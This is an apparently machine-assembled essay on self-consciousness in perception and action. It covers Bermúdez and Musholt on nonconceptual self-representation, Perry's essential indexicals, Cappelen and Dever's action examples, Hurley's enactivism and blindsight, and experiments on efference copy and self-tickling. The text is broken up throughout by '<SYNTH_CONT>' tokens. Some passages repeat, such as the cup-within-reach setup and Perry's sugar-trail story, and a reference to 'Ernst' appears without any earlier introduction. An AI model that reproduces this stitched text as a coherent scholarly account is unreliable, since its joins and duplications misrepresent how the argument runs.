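Suppose a woman walks through a room at speed v. A stationary object at distance r, at an angle θ from her direction of travel, drifts across her view at the rate (v sin θ)/r. An object straight ahead does not drift, because θ is zero. The rest of the scene streams outwards from that still point, which shows where she is heading. The flow stops when she stops. Student pilots learn to use this still point to see where their aircraft is going, and infants sway when an experimenter moves the walls around them.

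Other information comes from the perceiver's own body. Her brow, nose and cheeks form the edges of her visual field. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that her nose moves faster relative to the background than anything else she sees. Her hands look smallest at arm's length, whereas a ball she throws keeps looking smaller as it flies away.

Gibson also thought that people and animals see affordances, which are the actions their surroundings allow. A cup affords grasping if it is the right size for the perceiver's hand and within her reach. Seeing that she can grasp it therefore requires information about her body as well as the cup.

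But all of this could be self-related information without self-representation. How fast an object drifts depends on the woman's speed relative to the room. If she stood still and the room moved towards her at the same speed, the flow would be identical. Her visual system normally treats the surroundings as fixed, which is nearly always correct, but it could do so without containing anything that stands for her.

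### Bermúdez's three marks

Bermúdez argues that some perceptions are first-person because they share three features with "I"-thoughts. The clearest case is proprioception, the sense of where one's own limbs are.

When someone feels that her legs are crossed, it is no accident that the feeling concerns her, because proprioception carries information only about her own body. The feeling also directly affects how she acts. If she wants to stand up, she uncrosses her legs without first having to work out whose they are. Bermúdez also thinks her state is immune to error through misidentification, meaning that she could be wrong that her legs are crossed but not about whose legs she feels.

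These features distinguish her feeling from what Oedipus knew about the slayer of Laius, but they don't clearly distinguish it from the reading on a car's fuel gauge, which also carries information only about its own car. If a mechanic wired the gauge to switch the engine to a reserve tank, its reading would directly affect what the car does. The gauge may show the wrong level, but the error can't come from measuring another car's tank instead of its own. To show that the woman represents herself, Bermúdez needs to show that something in her state stands for her.

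### Perceiving from a place without representing oneself there

John Perry uses the term "unarticulated constituent" for something that a statement depends on but no part of it mentions. De Sá Pereira (2016), in *Self-Concernment without Self-Reference*, retells Perry's story of the Z-landers, who have never left Z-land. When they say "It is raining", their statement is true if it is raining in Z-land, and they take their umbrellas. Z-land is an unarticulated constituent of their weather reports, and they need no word for it because the reports never concern anywhere else. After visiting anthropologists give them mobile phones, the Z-landers have to say where it is raining when they tell their new friends abroad about the weather.

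Perry applies the same idea to vision. Schwenkler's *Vision, Self-Location, and the Phenomenology of the 'Point of View'* quotes a passage in which Perry sees a cup of coffee and picks it up. He must have learned where the cup was in relation to him, but no component of his visual experience is a perception of him. John Campbell similarly holds that vision represents things as "to the right", not as "to my right".

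Perry is inconsistent about whether the Z-landers' reports are about Z-land. In some passages he treats the report as a whole as being about Z-land, though no single word refers to it. In others, he treats Z-land only as the place where we check whether the report is true. François Recanati and de Sá Pereira take the second view. Applied to vision, this view makes the content of an experience a function such as "the cup is within x's reach", with nothing in the content that specifies x. The experience is correct if the function is true of whoever is having the experience.

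Kristina Musholt (2015) uses Perry's idea to reject nonconceptual self-consciousness. In *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, she agrees with Bermúdez that perception carries information about the perceiver and that people base "I"-thoughts on it, but she denies that perception represents the perceiver. On her view, the information concerns the perceiver because of how the perceiver receives it, and children come to represent themselves only as they learn to contrast themselves with other people.

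De Sá Pereira objects that Musholt wavers between Perry's two accounts. If an experience as a whole is about the perceiver, then it already has first-person content, as Bermúdez holds, whether or not a separate component stands for the perceiver. Musholt's position is therefore strongest if she sides with Recanati and leaves the perceiver out of the content.

One of Musholt's arguments is that a creature sees everything from its own position, so representing itself each time would take effort and gain it nothing. This argument holds only if the creature has no other use for such a representation. Schellenberg (2007) argues that it does, because perceivers can see an object's real shape or size from a particular point of view only by representing their own location as the place from which they see the object and would act on it. If she is right, perception includes more than Musholt allows,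 though a perceiver might represent that place only as "here".

Musholt's other argument starts from immunity to error. If perception doesn't represent the perceiver, it can't represent the wrong person. A woman who judges "The cup is near me" simply by trusting her eyes therefore can't be wrong about who the cup is near. Musholt can't see what would prevent perception from misrepresenting her if it did represent her.

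When Schwenkler asked whether this was meant to rule out every rival explanation, Musholt replied that her book probably does claim that, but that she wasn't certain she had a convincing argument for it. Bermúdez has a plausible rival explanation. The word "I" represents the speaker and never refers to the wrong person, because the rule for using it guarantees that it refers to whoever says it. Similarly, a component of perception could always represent whoever is perceiving. Musholt has explained why these judgements are immune to error, but has not shown that perception doesn't represent the perceiver.

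The review of Musholt's *Thinking about Oneself* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* suggests that part of the disagreement is verbal. Musholt acknowledges that she could have called implicit information about oneself a primitive form of self-consciousness, and in that sense self-consciousness would not depend on other people. She also suggests that the phenomenologists' pre-reflective self-consciousness may be awareness of this kind, with no representation of a self. But even if she and Bermúdez agreed on terminology, they would still disagree about whether anything in perception represents the perceiver.

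### Seeing a cup as within reach

Suppose a woman is sitting at a table with a cup 50 centimetres away, and she can reach 70 centimetres. She sees the cup as within reach, wants some coffee and picks it up. She sees the cup as *that* far away, not as 50 centimetres away, and Peacocke argues that perception represents distances without using any units.

Suppose a woman who wants coffee sees a cup within reach. On Bermúdez's view, her experience represents a relation between the cup and herself, roughly "That cup is within my reach". This content is nonconceptual, so she could have the experience without being able to think the corresponding thought. The content leads directly to action because the person who wants the coffee is the same person the experience represents as able to reach it.

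On Musholt's view, when a woman sees a cup within reach, her experience represents the cup as reachable but doesn't represent who can reach it. It doesn't need to, because her eyes and brain guide her own arm. When she then says "I can reach that cup", she makes explicit a fact about herself that was implicit in her experience.

On both views, her experience is correct exactly when the cup is within her reach. Both also predict the same arm movement, and would do so for a monkey reaching for a banana. We therefore can't tell which view is right by measuring only how accurately a creature reaches.

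### An illusion of turning

Schwenkler thinks vision represents the perceiver's location even when she can't see her own body. To support this, he describes a person sitting inside a large drum with vertical stripes on its inner wall. When the drum starts to turn, she sees it move. Soon it looks stationary, and it seems to her that she is spinning in the opposite direction. People often become dizzy and sick, though only the drum is moving.

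| Stage | Stripes move across her view | How the drum looks | How she seems to be moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drum turns | No | Still | Not at all |
| The drum has just started | Yes | Turning | Not at all |
| During the illusion | Yes | Still | Spinning |

A philosopher who thinks vision does not represent the perceiver can use the second and third columns but not the last. Those two columns are enough to tell the stages apart. But they imply that the illusion differs from the first stage only because stripes are moving across the perceiver's view, which they were already doing when she saw the drum turn. Schwenkler argues that in the illusion she also seems to be spinning herself, an appearance of motion that was absent before.

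He considers several ways of avoiding this conclusion. The woman doesn't have to *believe* she is spinning, since the illusion persists even if she knows how the drum works. He also doesn't think the spinning is only dizziness or a sensation from another sense, because in his view the illusion is most vivid in vision and people can weaken it by attending to their other senses. He acknowledges that this is an empirical question.

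Musholt answers that experiencing one's own motion might just be a particular way of experiencing motion, which Schwenkler mistakes for a representation of oneself. This answer needs more detail, because the woman sees everything from her own point of view at all three stages, and that can't explain why the third stage differs from the second.

Musholt could fill in the detail using Perry's weather reports. "Spinning" might work like "raining", so that the woman would experience spinning with no component representing who is spinning. Her experience would be false because she is not moving. Schwenkler has shown that vision can misrepresent a perceiver's own movement, but not that it represents the perceiver as the one who is moving. In his exchange with Musholt, he said he was unsure whether his argument works.

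### Whether self-representation without concepts is possible

Meeks thinks two of Bermúdez's claims about proprioception conflict. If proprioception represents the body, it must be able to misrepresent the body. If it is also immune to error through misidentification, it can be wrong about what is happening to the body but not about whose body it is.

An "I"-thought can be partly wrong because it has parts. In "My legs are crossed", one part refers to the thinker and another describes the position of her legs, so the second can be wrong while the first is right. Nonconceptual states are supposed to lack this structure, so Meeks concludes that if such a state misrepresents anything, nothing in it can be immune to error.

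Bermúdez does allow nonconceptual states some structure, including parts that a creature can recombine to a limited extent. This avoids the conflict, but Meeks asks why we shouldn't call those parts simple concepts. He thinks Bermúdez must either stop requiring immunity or abandon the sharp division between conceptual and nonconceptual content. De Sá Pereira doubts that a nonconceptual state can only be wrong as a whole. Someone might misperceive the colour of an object in front of her without any risk of mistaking which object she is looking at.

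De Sá Pereira directs his own objection mainly at Peacocke. In *The Mirror of the World* (2014), Peacocke defends a nonconceptual way of representing oneself that lies between merely having a point of view and having a concept of oneself. He calls it the nonconceptual parent of the first-person concept and, unlike Bermúdez, doesn't think a creature needs a body to have it. One of his examples is an animal that represents a predator as coming towards it. This representation is correct only if the predator is coming towards that particular animal, so Peacocke concludes that the animal must be part of what it represents. De Sá Pereira answers that the content "coming towards x" is enough, as long as we evaluate it for the animal having the experience.

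Peacocke's other argument is about combining information. Suppose an animal represents a pond as to its left and itself as running straight ahead. To use both facts, it has to register that they concern the same individual. A person could do this by drawing an inference with the concept "I". Peacocke suggests that an animal could instead keep a mental file on itself, in which its brain stores both facts and updates them as it moves.

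In reply, de Sá Pereira uses a dilemma to argue that there is no need for nonconceptual self-representation. If an animal's behaviour is good evidence that it represents a predator as coming towards itself, the same behaviour is good evidence that it represents itself as being in danger and as needing to run or climb a tree. In that case, it can combine its representation of itself with many others, so it satisfies the Generality Constraint and has a concept of itself. If the behaviour is not good evidence of self-representation, it is simpler to suppose that the animal represents only the predator as coming.

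An animal escaping from predators might freely combine its representation of itself with representations of being in danger, needing to run and needing to climb, yet be unable to use it in any other activity. The dilemma would succeed if animals could recombine everything or nothing, but Peacocke seems to have in mind just this kind of animal, which can recombine only some things. Clapp and Duhau's work suggests that nobody has established how much recombination a concept requires. Whether we call the animal's representation of itself a simple concept or a nonconceptual one therefore matters less than how many things the animal can do with it.

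### What would tell the two views apart

The clearest sign that a creature represents itself would be that it is sometimes mistaken about *who* it is representing. A mistake about its own movement is not enough, since both views can explain the illusion of movement in the drum.

Unusual sources of information don't settle the matter either. Suppose a woman wears goggles that show her the view from a camera on another person's head. She sees a cup as within reach, but when she reaches for it, she misses. Bermúdez can say that her experience falsely represents the cup as within her reach, while Musholt can say that it represents the cup as reachable, which is false for her. Neither has to say that she confused herself with the other person. When a reader asked Musholt about creatures whose sense of their limbs might come from someone else's body, she answered that immunity only has to hold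 in the actual world, where that sense is always about the perceiver.

A creature that also keeps track of what others can do provides a better test. Suppose the woman passes the cup to a child because he can't reach it. She distinguishes what is reachable for her from what is reachable for him, much as the Z-landers had to distinguish their own weather from other people's once they had phones. Even this doesn't prove that she represents herself, because she could represent the cup simply as "reachable" when she can reach it and as "reachable for the child" when he can.

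It would be more revealing if an animal confused the two cases. For example, a monkey might see a burr on another monkey's back and then search its own. If experimenters could rule out imitation, the best explanation might be that the monkey had attributed the other's burr to itself. To make that mistake, it would need a representation of itself to which it could attach the wrong information.

Such a mistake wouldn't refute Bermúdez's claim about immunity. Wittgenstein's injured man can't be wrong about whose pain he feels, though he can be wrong about whose arm he sees. Similarly, the monkey could be wrong about whose back has the burr it sees, even if it can't be wrong about whose back it feels itching. Musholt could accept that this monkey represents itself when it compares itself with others but deny that it does so when it reaches for a banana.

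## What acting requires an agent to know about itself

Bermúdez and Musholt disagree about what a woman's experience represents when she reaches for a cup, but both predict the same reach. Other actions seem to depend more obviously on a thought about oneself. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter with his cart, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap. When he finally realized that he was that shopper, he stopped and straightened the sack in his cart.

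John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry was making a mess would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which also contains "I". Picking out the right man isn't enough either. If Perry had seen his own reflection in a mirror at the end of the aisle without recognizing it, he could have said truly "He is making a mess", and he would have walked faster to catch him.

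"I", "now" and "here" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. Perry calls an indexical essential if the explanation of what someone did no longer works when the indexical is replaced with another expression for the same thing. "Now" is an example, since a professor who has believed all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up only when he realizes that it starts now.

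In 1979, David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world that can be stated without indexicals. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that believing something about oneself means ascribing a property to oneself, which is different from believing that the world is a certain way.

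Perry distinguishes what a person believes from the state she is in when she believes it. Shoppers who would say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, which leads each of them to check their own cart, although each believes something about a different person. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

### Whether every action needs a first-person thought

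The sugar trail shows at most that some actions need a first-person thought. Many philosophers have concluded that all intentional actions do. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, reject this with the example of François, who is about to be shot and ducks under a table. They think the following explanation can be complete:

- François believes that François is about to be shot.
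- He wants François not to be shot.
- He believes that if François ducks under the table, François will not be shot.
- He ducks under the table.

A bystander could have the same beliefs and desire as François without ducking. Cappelen and Dever suggest that agents act on an intention only when it matches something in their inventory of possible actions. François can make François duck and the bystander can't, so the bystander's intention has no effect. They claim only that an agent could work this way, not that people do, but a single possible agent of this kind would refute a claim about all actions.

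Bermúdez replies that François might have forgotten who he is. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Understanding 'I'*, a review of Bermúdez's book of that name, set out his argument as follows:

1. An explanation of an action is incomplete if someone could have all the beliefs and desires it mentions and still not perform the action.
2. Someone who has all the beliefs and desires in an impersonal explanation won't perform the action if she believes she is not the person they are about.
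3. It is always possible to have those beliefs and desires and yet believe this.
4. Impersonal explanations are therefore always incomplete.

Cappelen and Dever object that premise 1 demands too much. Alex wants water, believes there is water in the glass and picks it up. Her desire and belief explain what she did, even though she could have had both while tied to a chair. She also wouldn't have picked up the glass if she had believed this would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but nobody thinks an explanation of her action must mention torture. Explanations of actions assume normal conditions, and people normally know who they are.

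Bermúdez could answer that these cases differ. If Alex believed that lifting the glass would cause torture, she would still have a reason to lift it, though a much stronger reason not to. If François believes he is someone else, his wish to save François gives him no reason to duck. This suggests that "I am François" is part of his reason and not just a normal condition. But it doesn't show that a person who has never been confused about his identity needs a separate belief to connect his wish with his own legs, because the way he is built might connect them.

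Some actions also have explanations that don't mention the agent. Herman sees that his daughter Nora is in danger, believes she will be safe if the door is closed, and closes it. Premise 2 doesn't apply to him, because none of these beliefs and desires is about Herman. Morgan makes the same criticism and thinks attitudes about times provide a better argument than attitudes about agents. The example of Perry's professor suggests why, since he must register that it is noon *now* whoever he is. But such an argument would show that agents need to keep track of the time, not that they need to be aware of themselves.

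Cappelen and Dever also imagine a robot with a map of its surroundings. The map shows the robot's position in the same way as any other object's, with the label "R". The robot's program for putting a book on a table is to find the book nearest to R, close the distance between R and the book, and carry the book to the table. They say that the robot represents itself only as one object among many and does not know which one it is.

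The label does have one special role, because the program uses R's position to decide how to drive the robot's own motors. If an engineer attached the label to a different robot by mistake, this robot would steer by the other's position and probably hit something. Cappelen and Dever argue that if "first-personal" just means whatever is needed to produce action, it is trivially true that all action needs something first-personal. Calling R the robot's "I" just because it has this role would make the claim trivial in the same way. The claim that action needs something first-personal is interesting only if it requires more than a label connected to motors, and nobody in this debate has shown that acting requires more.

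### Agents with no word for themselves

The shopper could make his mistake because he could think of the same man both as the person spilling sugar and as himself. A creature that can't think of itself in more than one way can't make that mistake, so it doesn't need an "I"-thought to correct it.

In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) says his point was that an indexical conveys information to someone else that another word for the same thing would not. He says he never claimed that people need an indexical inside their minds in order to act. An animal's senses inform it about what is happening in and around it at that moment, without any inner word for "I" or "now". The movement Perry makes to pick up a mug of beer would bring a drink to anyone sitting where he is, just as anyone who scratches her back relieves her own itch.

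Tyler Burge similarly holds that many animals perceive and act using an egocentric frame of reference, and that this falls short of self-consciousness. Suppose a frog sees a fly 12 centimetres away and 30 degrees to its left. The distance and angle are measured from the frog, which is the origin of the frame. The origin matters to the frog because the frog can eat only what comes close. But the frog can use the frame without representing anything as being at the origin, let alone representing that thing as itself.

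The kitten that pounces on its tail is more like Perry's shopper than the frog is, because it can both see the tail and feel it. But it might not need to think "That is my tail" to correct its mistake. If it bites too hard, the pain may be enough to make it let go.

### Acting for reasons without concepts

In 1997 Susan Hurley argued that two kinds of self-consciousness are available to agents without concepts, if those agents are conscious. She first had to show that such creatures can act intentionally. Plants respond to light, but they don't act. An animal that sees food may eat it, leave it or wait, depending on how hungry it is and what else it has noticed. For Hurley, the animal acts intentionally if what it does depends on what it perceives and wants in a way that can be more or less rational.

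Rationality in this sense requires consistency. According to decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* should not prefer *c* to *a*. Hurley imagines rats that prefer sex to food, food to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to sex. Suppose one of these rats has food and can press a lever to exchange what it has. It exchanges the food for sex, the sex for protection from a shock, and the protection for food, so after three presses it has gained nothing.

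The rat's preferences are inconsistent whether or not it can use its representation of food in other thoughts, an ability that Evans's Generality Constraint requires for having concepts. Hurley concludes that norms of consistency can apply to an animal that can't recombine what it represents, so such an animal can act for reasons without having concepts.

Hurley thinks there must be limits on what we can plausibly take an animal to want. Without them, we could always deny that an animal is inconsistent, as we could with the rat by treating "food instead of sex" and "food instead of protection" as two different things it might want. No behaviour could then count as inconsistent, and calling an animal consistent would be uninformative. Hurley also thinks that describing an animal as inconsistent makes sense only if most of what it does is consistent.

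Hurley argues that acting for a reason is different from being able to justify oneself. This is her answer to critics who might say that only observers apply these norms, since the rat has no idea that its preferences are circular. She admits that she only sketches an argument for this distinction and assumes that creatures without concepts can have intentions.

### Telling one's own movement from the world's

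Hurley calls the first kind perspectival self-consciousness. It depends on keeping track of how one's actions affect what one perceives. When a woman turns her head to the right, a stationary cup in front of her moves to the left in her visual field. She expects this, so the cup looks stationary. If she turns her head and the cup stays in the same place in her visual field, she sees it as moving.

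Suppose we measure all movements in degrees, counting movement to the right as positive. Then:

image shift = object motion − head motion

When a person turns her head, her visual system must add the head motion to the image shift to get an object's motion. If she turns 10 degrees to the right and the image shifts 10 degrees to the left, the object has moved −10 + 10 = 0 degrees. If the image doesn't shift during the same turn, the object has moved 0 + 10 = 10 degrees to the right.

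Without a value for the head motion, there is one equation with two unknowns, the head's motion and the cup's. An image shift of 10 degrees to the left could mean that she turned 10 degrees to the right and the cup stayed still, that her head stayed still and the cup moved 10 degrees to the left, or that she turned 4 degrees to the right while the cup moved 6 degrees to the left. The table shows what happens if her visual system uses the wrong value for the head motion.

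| What happens | Actual head motion | Head motion used | Image shift | Object motion she perceives | Actual object motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She turns her head | 10° right | 10° right | 10° left | None | None |
| She turns her head and the cup keeps pace | 10° right | 10° right | None | 10° right | 10° right |
| Someone turns her head without her noticing | 10° right | None | 10° left | 10° left | None |
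| She tries to turn, but paralysis stops her and she doesn't notice | None | 10° right | None | 10° right | None |

In the last two cases her eyes are working properly, but she sees a stationary cup as moving because she is wrong about her own movement. Passengers make a similar mistake when the train on the next track pulls out and they think their own has started. In the paralysis case, the error comes from what she is *trying* to do. Hurley cites reports that people with paralysed eye muscles see the world jump sideways when they try to move their eyes.

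This is one reason Hurley goes further than Gibson. Gibson thought a perceiver gets as much useful information from being moved passively as from moving herself, and he saw no need for an efference copy, an internal copy of a motor command. Hurley thinks both sources matter. She also thinks perception and action depend on each other, because what the woman sees depends partly on what she is trying to do, and what she tries to do depends on what she sees.

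*Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* points out that such cases show how perception works in creatures that move, but don't by themselves prove that perception requires the ability to act. Hurley's more general argument concerns what makes several experiences part of one point of view. Kant's answer was that a person must be able to attach "I think" to each of them. Hurley objects that this would probably exclude animals. She also argues that if seeing a pencil and seeing red need something to unite them, a third state representing them as belonging together can't do it, because something would then have to unite all three.

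The same argument suggests why Hurley explains self-consciousness by what a creature can do with the information it has, rather than by adding a representation of the self. A creature might have a component that represents it without recognizing that it is the one represented, just as Ernst failed to recognize his own voice on the message.

But not every use of information about oneself counts. When a person's head turns right, a reflex turns her eyes left to keep her view steady, largely regardless of what she wants. For Hurley, the information belongs to the whole animal only if its effect on action varies with the animal's intentions. A cat that has just turned its head might use a mouse's direction to pounce, wait or move round behind it.

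On Hurley's view, a creature that keeps track of how its perceptions depend on its actions has a perspective, but it has perspectival self-consciousness only if conscious contents are involved. She allows that a creature might do this tracking entirely unconsciously.

### Acting because the light flashed

Hurley's other kind of self-consciousness is access to the contents of one's conscious states. She explains it partly through people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual areas of the brain and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter asks them to point to lights there, they tend to protest that they can't. If persuaded to guess whenever they hear a cue, they are often very accurate, which surprises them. But they don't point to the lights unprompted.

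Information about the light affects where they point, but it isn't their reason for pointing. They intend to guess when they hear the cue. Someone who sees the light can intend to push a lever if it flashes, and can then push the lever *because* it flashed. Hurley calls this intentional access, and says that it requires a person to be able to:

- form an intention that depends on the information, such as "If the light flashes, push the lever"; and
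- try to act on that information without needing a cue.

The attempt doesn't have to succeed. A woman who tries to push the lever because the light flashed has access to the information that it flashed, even if her hand suddenly becomes paralysed.

The test doesn't require language, because it depends on the intention an agent acts on, not the instructions it receives. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig studied monkeys with blindsight that could locate lights in their blind field when they had to choose a position. When the monkeys could also indicate that there had been no light, they responded to these lights as if there had been none. Tirin Moore and colleagues found that monkeys with similar brain damage could move their eyes to such lights when cued, but not otherwise. The results suggest that these monkeys were doing something like guessing.

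It is less clear why intentional access should count as *self*-consciousness, since the intention to push a lever if a light flashes is about a light and a lever. Hurley emphasizes this because it distinguishes her view from Rosenthal's, which requires a person to have a thought about her own mental state. She replies that intentional access is a more general form of an ability adults have. An adult can form beliefs about what she is experiencing and use them in reasoning, while a monkey can use what it experiences as a reason to act.

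But the monkey acts on a fact about the light. Someone who denies that every experience includes awareness of that experience can accept all of Hurley's evidence and still say that the monkey is aware only of the light. So intentional access is more convincing as a condition for being conscious of the light than as a kind of self-awareness.

Hurley claims that consciousness requires agency, but not that every agent is conscious. She allows that a sophisticated robot might be an agent without being conscious. She also accepts that Ned Block's imagined case of "superblindsight" is possible. In this case, a patient learns to prompt herself to guess and so acts on the light without a cue, yet still sees nothing. Hurley suggests that a *living* thing with both a perspective and intentional access may be conscious, mainly because doubts about such an animal's consciousness are so hard to take seriously.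 That makes the suggestion attractive, but it doesn't explain why being alive would make the difference.

Blindsight doesn't settle whether consciousness depends on agency or the reverse. Patients might be unable to form the intention because they don't see the light, or they might not see the light because they can't form the intention. The first explanation isn't enough for Hurley's argument, because it makes the missing experience the cause of the missing intention.

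### Knowing what one is doing

A woman writing a letter usually doesn't have to watch her hand to know what she is doing. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe called this knowledge without observation. Bermúdez's *First Person Awareness of Agency* (2018) quotes her comparison with knowing the position of one's limbs. Just as a man ordinarily knows that his knee is bent without relying on a tingle in it as a sign, the woman knows that she is writing without inferring it from a feeling that accompanies writing.

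Bermúdez disagrees. He thinks people judge "I am writing" for reasons that their experience supplies. But he considers it unhelpful to say that they judge they are acting because they have a feeling of acting. Researchers often test for this feeling by asking people to judge whether they are acting, so the feeling doesn't independently support the judgement. He therefore looks for simpler things a person might be aware of, such as a movement, its goal, the intention to reach that goal by moving, and her control over the movement.

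The judgement "I am writing" uses concepts. On Anscombe's account, a person may also know her action under one description but not another. A woman writing a letter may know that she is writing it but not that she is using up the last of the ink. This makes her knowledge look conceptual, although Anscombe ascribed intentions to animals too, and described a cat as stalking a bird by crouching and slinking along.

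A cat stalking a bird can presumably adjust its steps when the bird hops sideways, without being able to think "I am stalking a bird". It may therefore keep track of its movement, its goal and its control over the movement without having any concepts. But Bermúdez begins by saying that being aware of oneself as doing something means being able to judge that one is doing it. By that standard, the cat is not aware of itself as stalking. To count it as self-aware, we would have to accept a less demanding kind of awareness, and its ability to adjust its steps does not show that it has even that.

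### From using information to being aware of oneself

The same difficulty affects Hurley's argument for perspectival self-consciousness, which is weakest in the step from 3 to 4:

1. To see whether an object is moving, a moving animal must use information about its own movement.
2. This information belongs to the whole animal, because its effect on what the animal does depends on what the animal wants.
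3. The animal is conscious.
4. It is therefore conscious of itself.

The animal may not be conscious of the information about its own movement. In the first row of the table, the woman's visual system had to take account of a 10 degree turn for her to see that the cup was stationary, but she may have been conscious only of the cup. Similarly, the people who caught balls in the study by Reed and colleagues were aware of the ball but apparently not of how their gaze was rising.

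Cappelen and Dever use catching a ball to illustrate what they call the overrepresentation fallacy, the mistake of thinking that if an action succeeds only when the agent stands in the right relation to something, the agent must represent that thing. A catcher doesn't need beliefs about how fast the tangent of her gaze angle is rising, and in their view nothing in her has to represent that rate, as long as her body responds to it in the right way.

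Hurley could meet part of this objection by combining her two ideas to show that an animal has intentional access to information about its *own* movement. Suppose an experimenter trains a monkey to push the left lever after it has turned its own head and the right lever after a machine has turned its head by the same amount. A spot on the wall stays still, and its image shifts by the same amount in both cases. If the monkey chose correctly without a cue for when to respond, this would suggest that it can use its own activity as a reason for acting and not only to correct what it sees.

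Even then, the monkey might not be aware of the activity as its own. It might register only whether a turn was active or passive, without representing who turned, just as the Z-landers reported rain without representing where it was raining.

In *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, Thompson rejects the assumption that self-awareness requires a representation of oneself. Following Husserl, he describes the body as the "zero point" from which everything else appears near or far, left or right. A person usually experiences her body as what she perceives and acts with, not as another object she perceives. On this view, she is aware of herself in being able to tilt her head or walk round a table to see its other side. If Thompson is right, the monkey could be aware of itself without a mental representation of itself.

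Burge can accept that perception has a zero point, since an egocentric frame has an origin. A ship's radar also displays everything at a distance and direction from the ship, but it isn't aware of the ship. In a better example from Thompson, someone picks up a cup of hot tea and feels the heat in her fingers while attending to the cup. She seems to be aware of her own body as well as the cup, but the example is convincing because of the feeling in her fingers, not the position from which she sees the cup.

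## Experiments on how adults sense their own movement and body

A woman turning her head needs information about the turn to see that a cup is stationary. Her visual system could get this information from sensors in her neck and inner ear, which respond once her head is moving. It could also get it from a copy of her brain's command to turn, which could arrive before her head moves.

According to Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, two research groups independently proposed such a signal in 1950. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, working in Germany, called it an efference copy. Roger Sperry, in the United States, called it a corollary discharge. Many biologists use the terms interchangeably, but strictly an efference copy is the kind of corollary discharge that cancels the expected effects of a movement:

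1. The brain sends a motor command to the muscles.
2. It sends a copy of the command to a sensory area.
3. The copy yields a prediction of how the movement will change what the senses register.
4. The sensory area compares this prediction with what the senses actually register.
5. The brain treats any remainder as the effect of something outside the body.

### Flies and fish with reversed vision

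Von Holst and Mittelstaedt studied a fly walking inside a cylinder with vertical stripes. When the cylinder turned, the fly turned with it, a reflex that keeps an animal's view steady. When the cylinder was still, the fly could turn freely, even though this also swept the stripes across its eyes. The researchers then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which made the stripes seem to move the opposite way. As soon as the fly began to turn in either direction, it circled without stopping. This suggests that voluntary movement does not simply switch the reflex off, because reversing the view would then have made no difference.

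Suppose a normal fly turns left at 10 degrees per second. The stripes sweep right across its view at 10 degrees per second, as the efference copy predicts, so subtracting the prediction leaves zero and the reflex isn't triggered. If the fly's head is upside down, the stripes sweep left at the same speed, but the prediction is still 10 degrees per second to the right. Subtracting it leaves 20 degrees per second to the left, as if the cylinder were turning that way. The fly turns further left to follow it, which increases the mismatch.

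Sperry rotated one eye of a fish by 180 degrees and covered the other, and the fish circled too. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual area of the brain, that received input from the rotated eye. Removing the balance organs or several other brain areas had no effect. He concluded that signals from the eye and signals about movement probably combine in the tectum.

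But the circling does not prove that the fly has an efference copy. *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation* (Heisenberg and Wolf, 1979) notes that Mittelstaedt himself realized this a year later. A fly without an efference copy could still turn if its urge to turn were stronger than the reflex opposing it. Reversing its view would make the reflex add to every turn, and the fly would circle.

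The timing of brain activity provides better evidence. When a macaque moves its eyes in total darkness, some cells in its midbrain become less active slightly before the eyes move, so sensations from the movement are unlikely to be the cause. Experimenters can also paralyse an animal's muscles and record its motor commands. Fukutomi and Carlson explain that if a command still changes activity in a sensory area, the change can't come from feeling the movement, because the animal hasn't moved.

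Fish have no language, so this mechanism does not require it. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (2021) makes a much stronger claim, that the signal plays a crucial part in consciousness, as several authors have argued since 1950. Even if it does, the subtraction need not make the animal aware of *itself*, because it removes the effects of the animal's own movement and leaves information about the world. The copy is self-related information, but the circuit receives only the animal's own motor commands, so it does not need to represent the animal that issued them.

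In *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021) use "body-self" to mean the organization that allows an animal to sense and act as a single unit, which is more basic than a conscious self. In their view, an animal doesn't need a corollary discharge to sense the effects of its own actions. For example, a sponge has no nervous system, but it pumps water through its body, and some of its cells can signal when the flow stops.

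### Why people cannot tickle themselves

In 1971, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues tested tickling with an apparatus that stroked the sole of the foot. *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* describes how a person either worked the apparatus herself, rested her hand on it while it moved, or left it to someone else. The strokes tickled least when she worked the apparatus, more when her hand moved passively with it, and most when she left it to someone else. When her hand moved passively, her brain sent no command to move it, but she could still feel it moving. Both the command and the feeling of movement therefore seem to reduce the tickle.

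In a later experiment, people moved one robot with the left hand while a second robot stroked the right palm. The stroke felt more ticklish as the delay between the movement and the stroke grew from zero to 200 milliseconds, even though the movement and the stroke themselves stayed the same. We would expect this if the brain predicts when a touch will come.

Kilteni (2025), in *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*, reports that self-produced touch feels weaker to almost everyone tested (315 of 322 people). Brain imaging also shows less activity in areas that process touch. Kilteni acknowledges that most researchers consider this weakening the most likely reason people can't tickle themselves, but argues that nobody has yet shown it. The imaging studies used taps and pushes that don't tickle, or light strokes that produce an itchy sensation people can easily give themselves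 with a feather. None used the firm, rapid touch on the ribs or armpits that makes people laugh. People feel their own touch on their arm more weakly than someone else's, but they usually feel no tickle at all when they try to tickle their own armpit.

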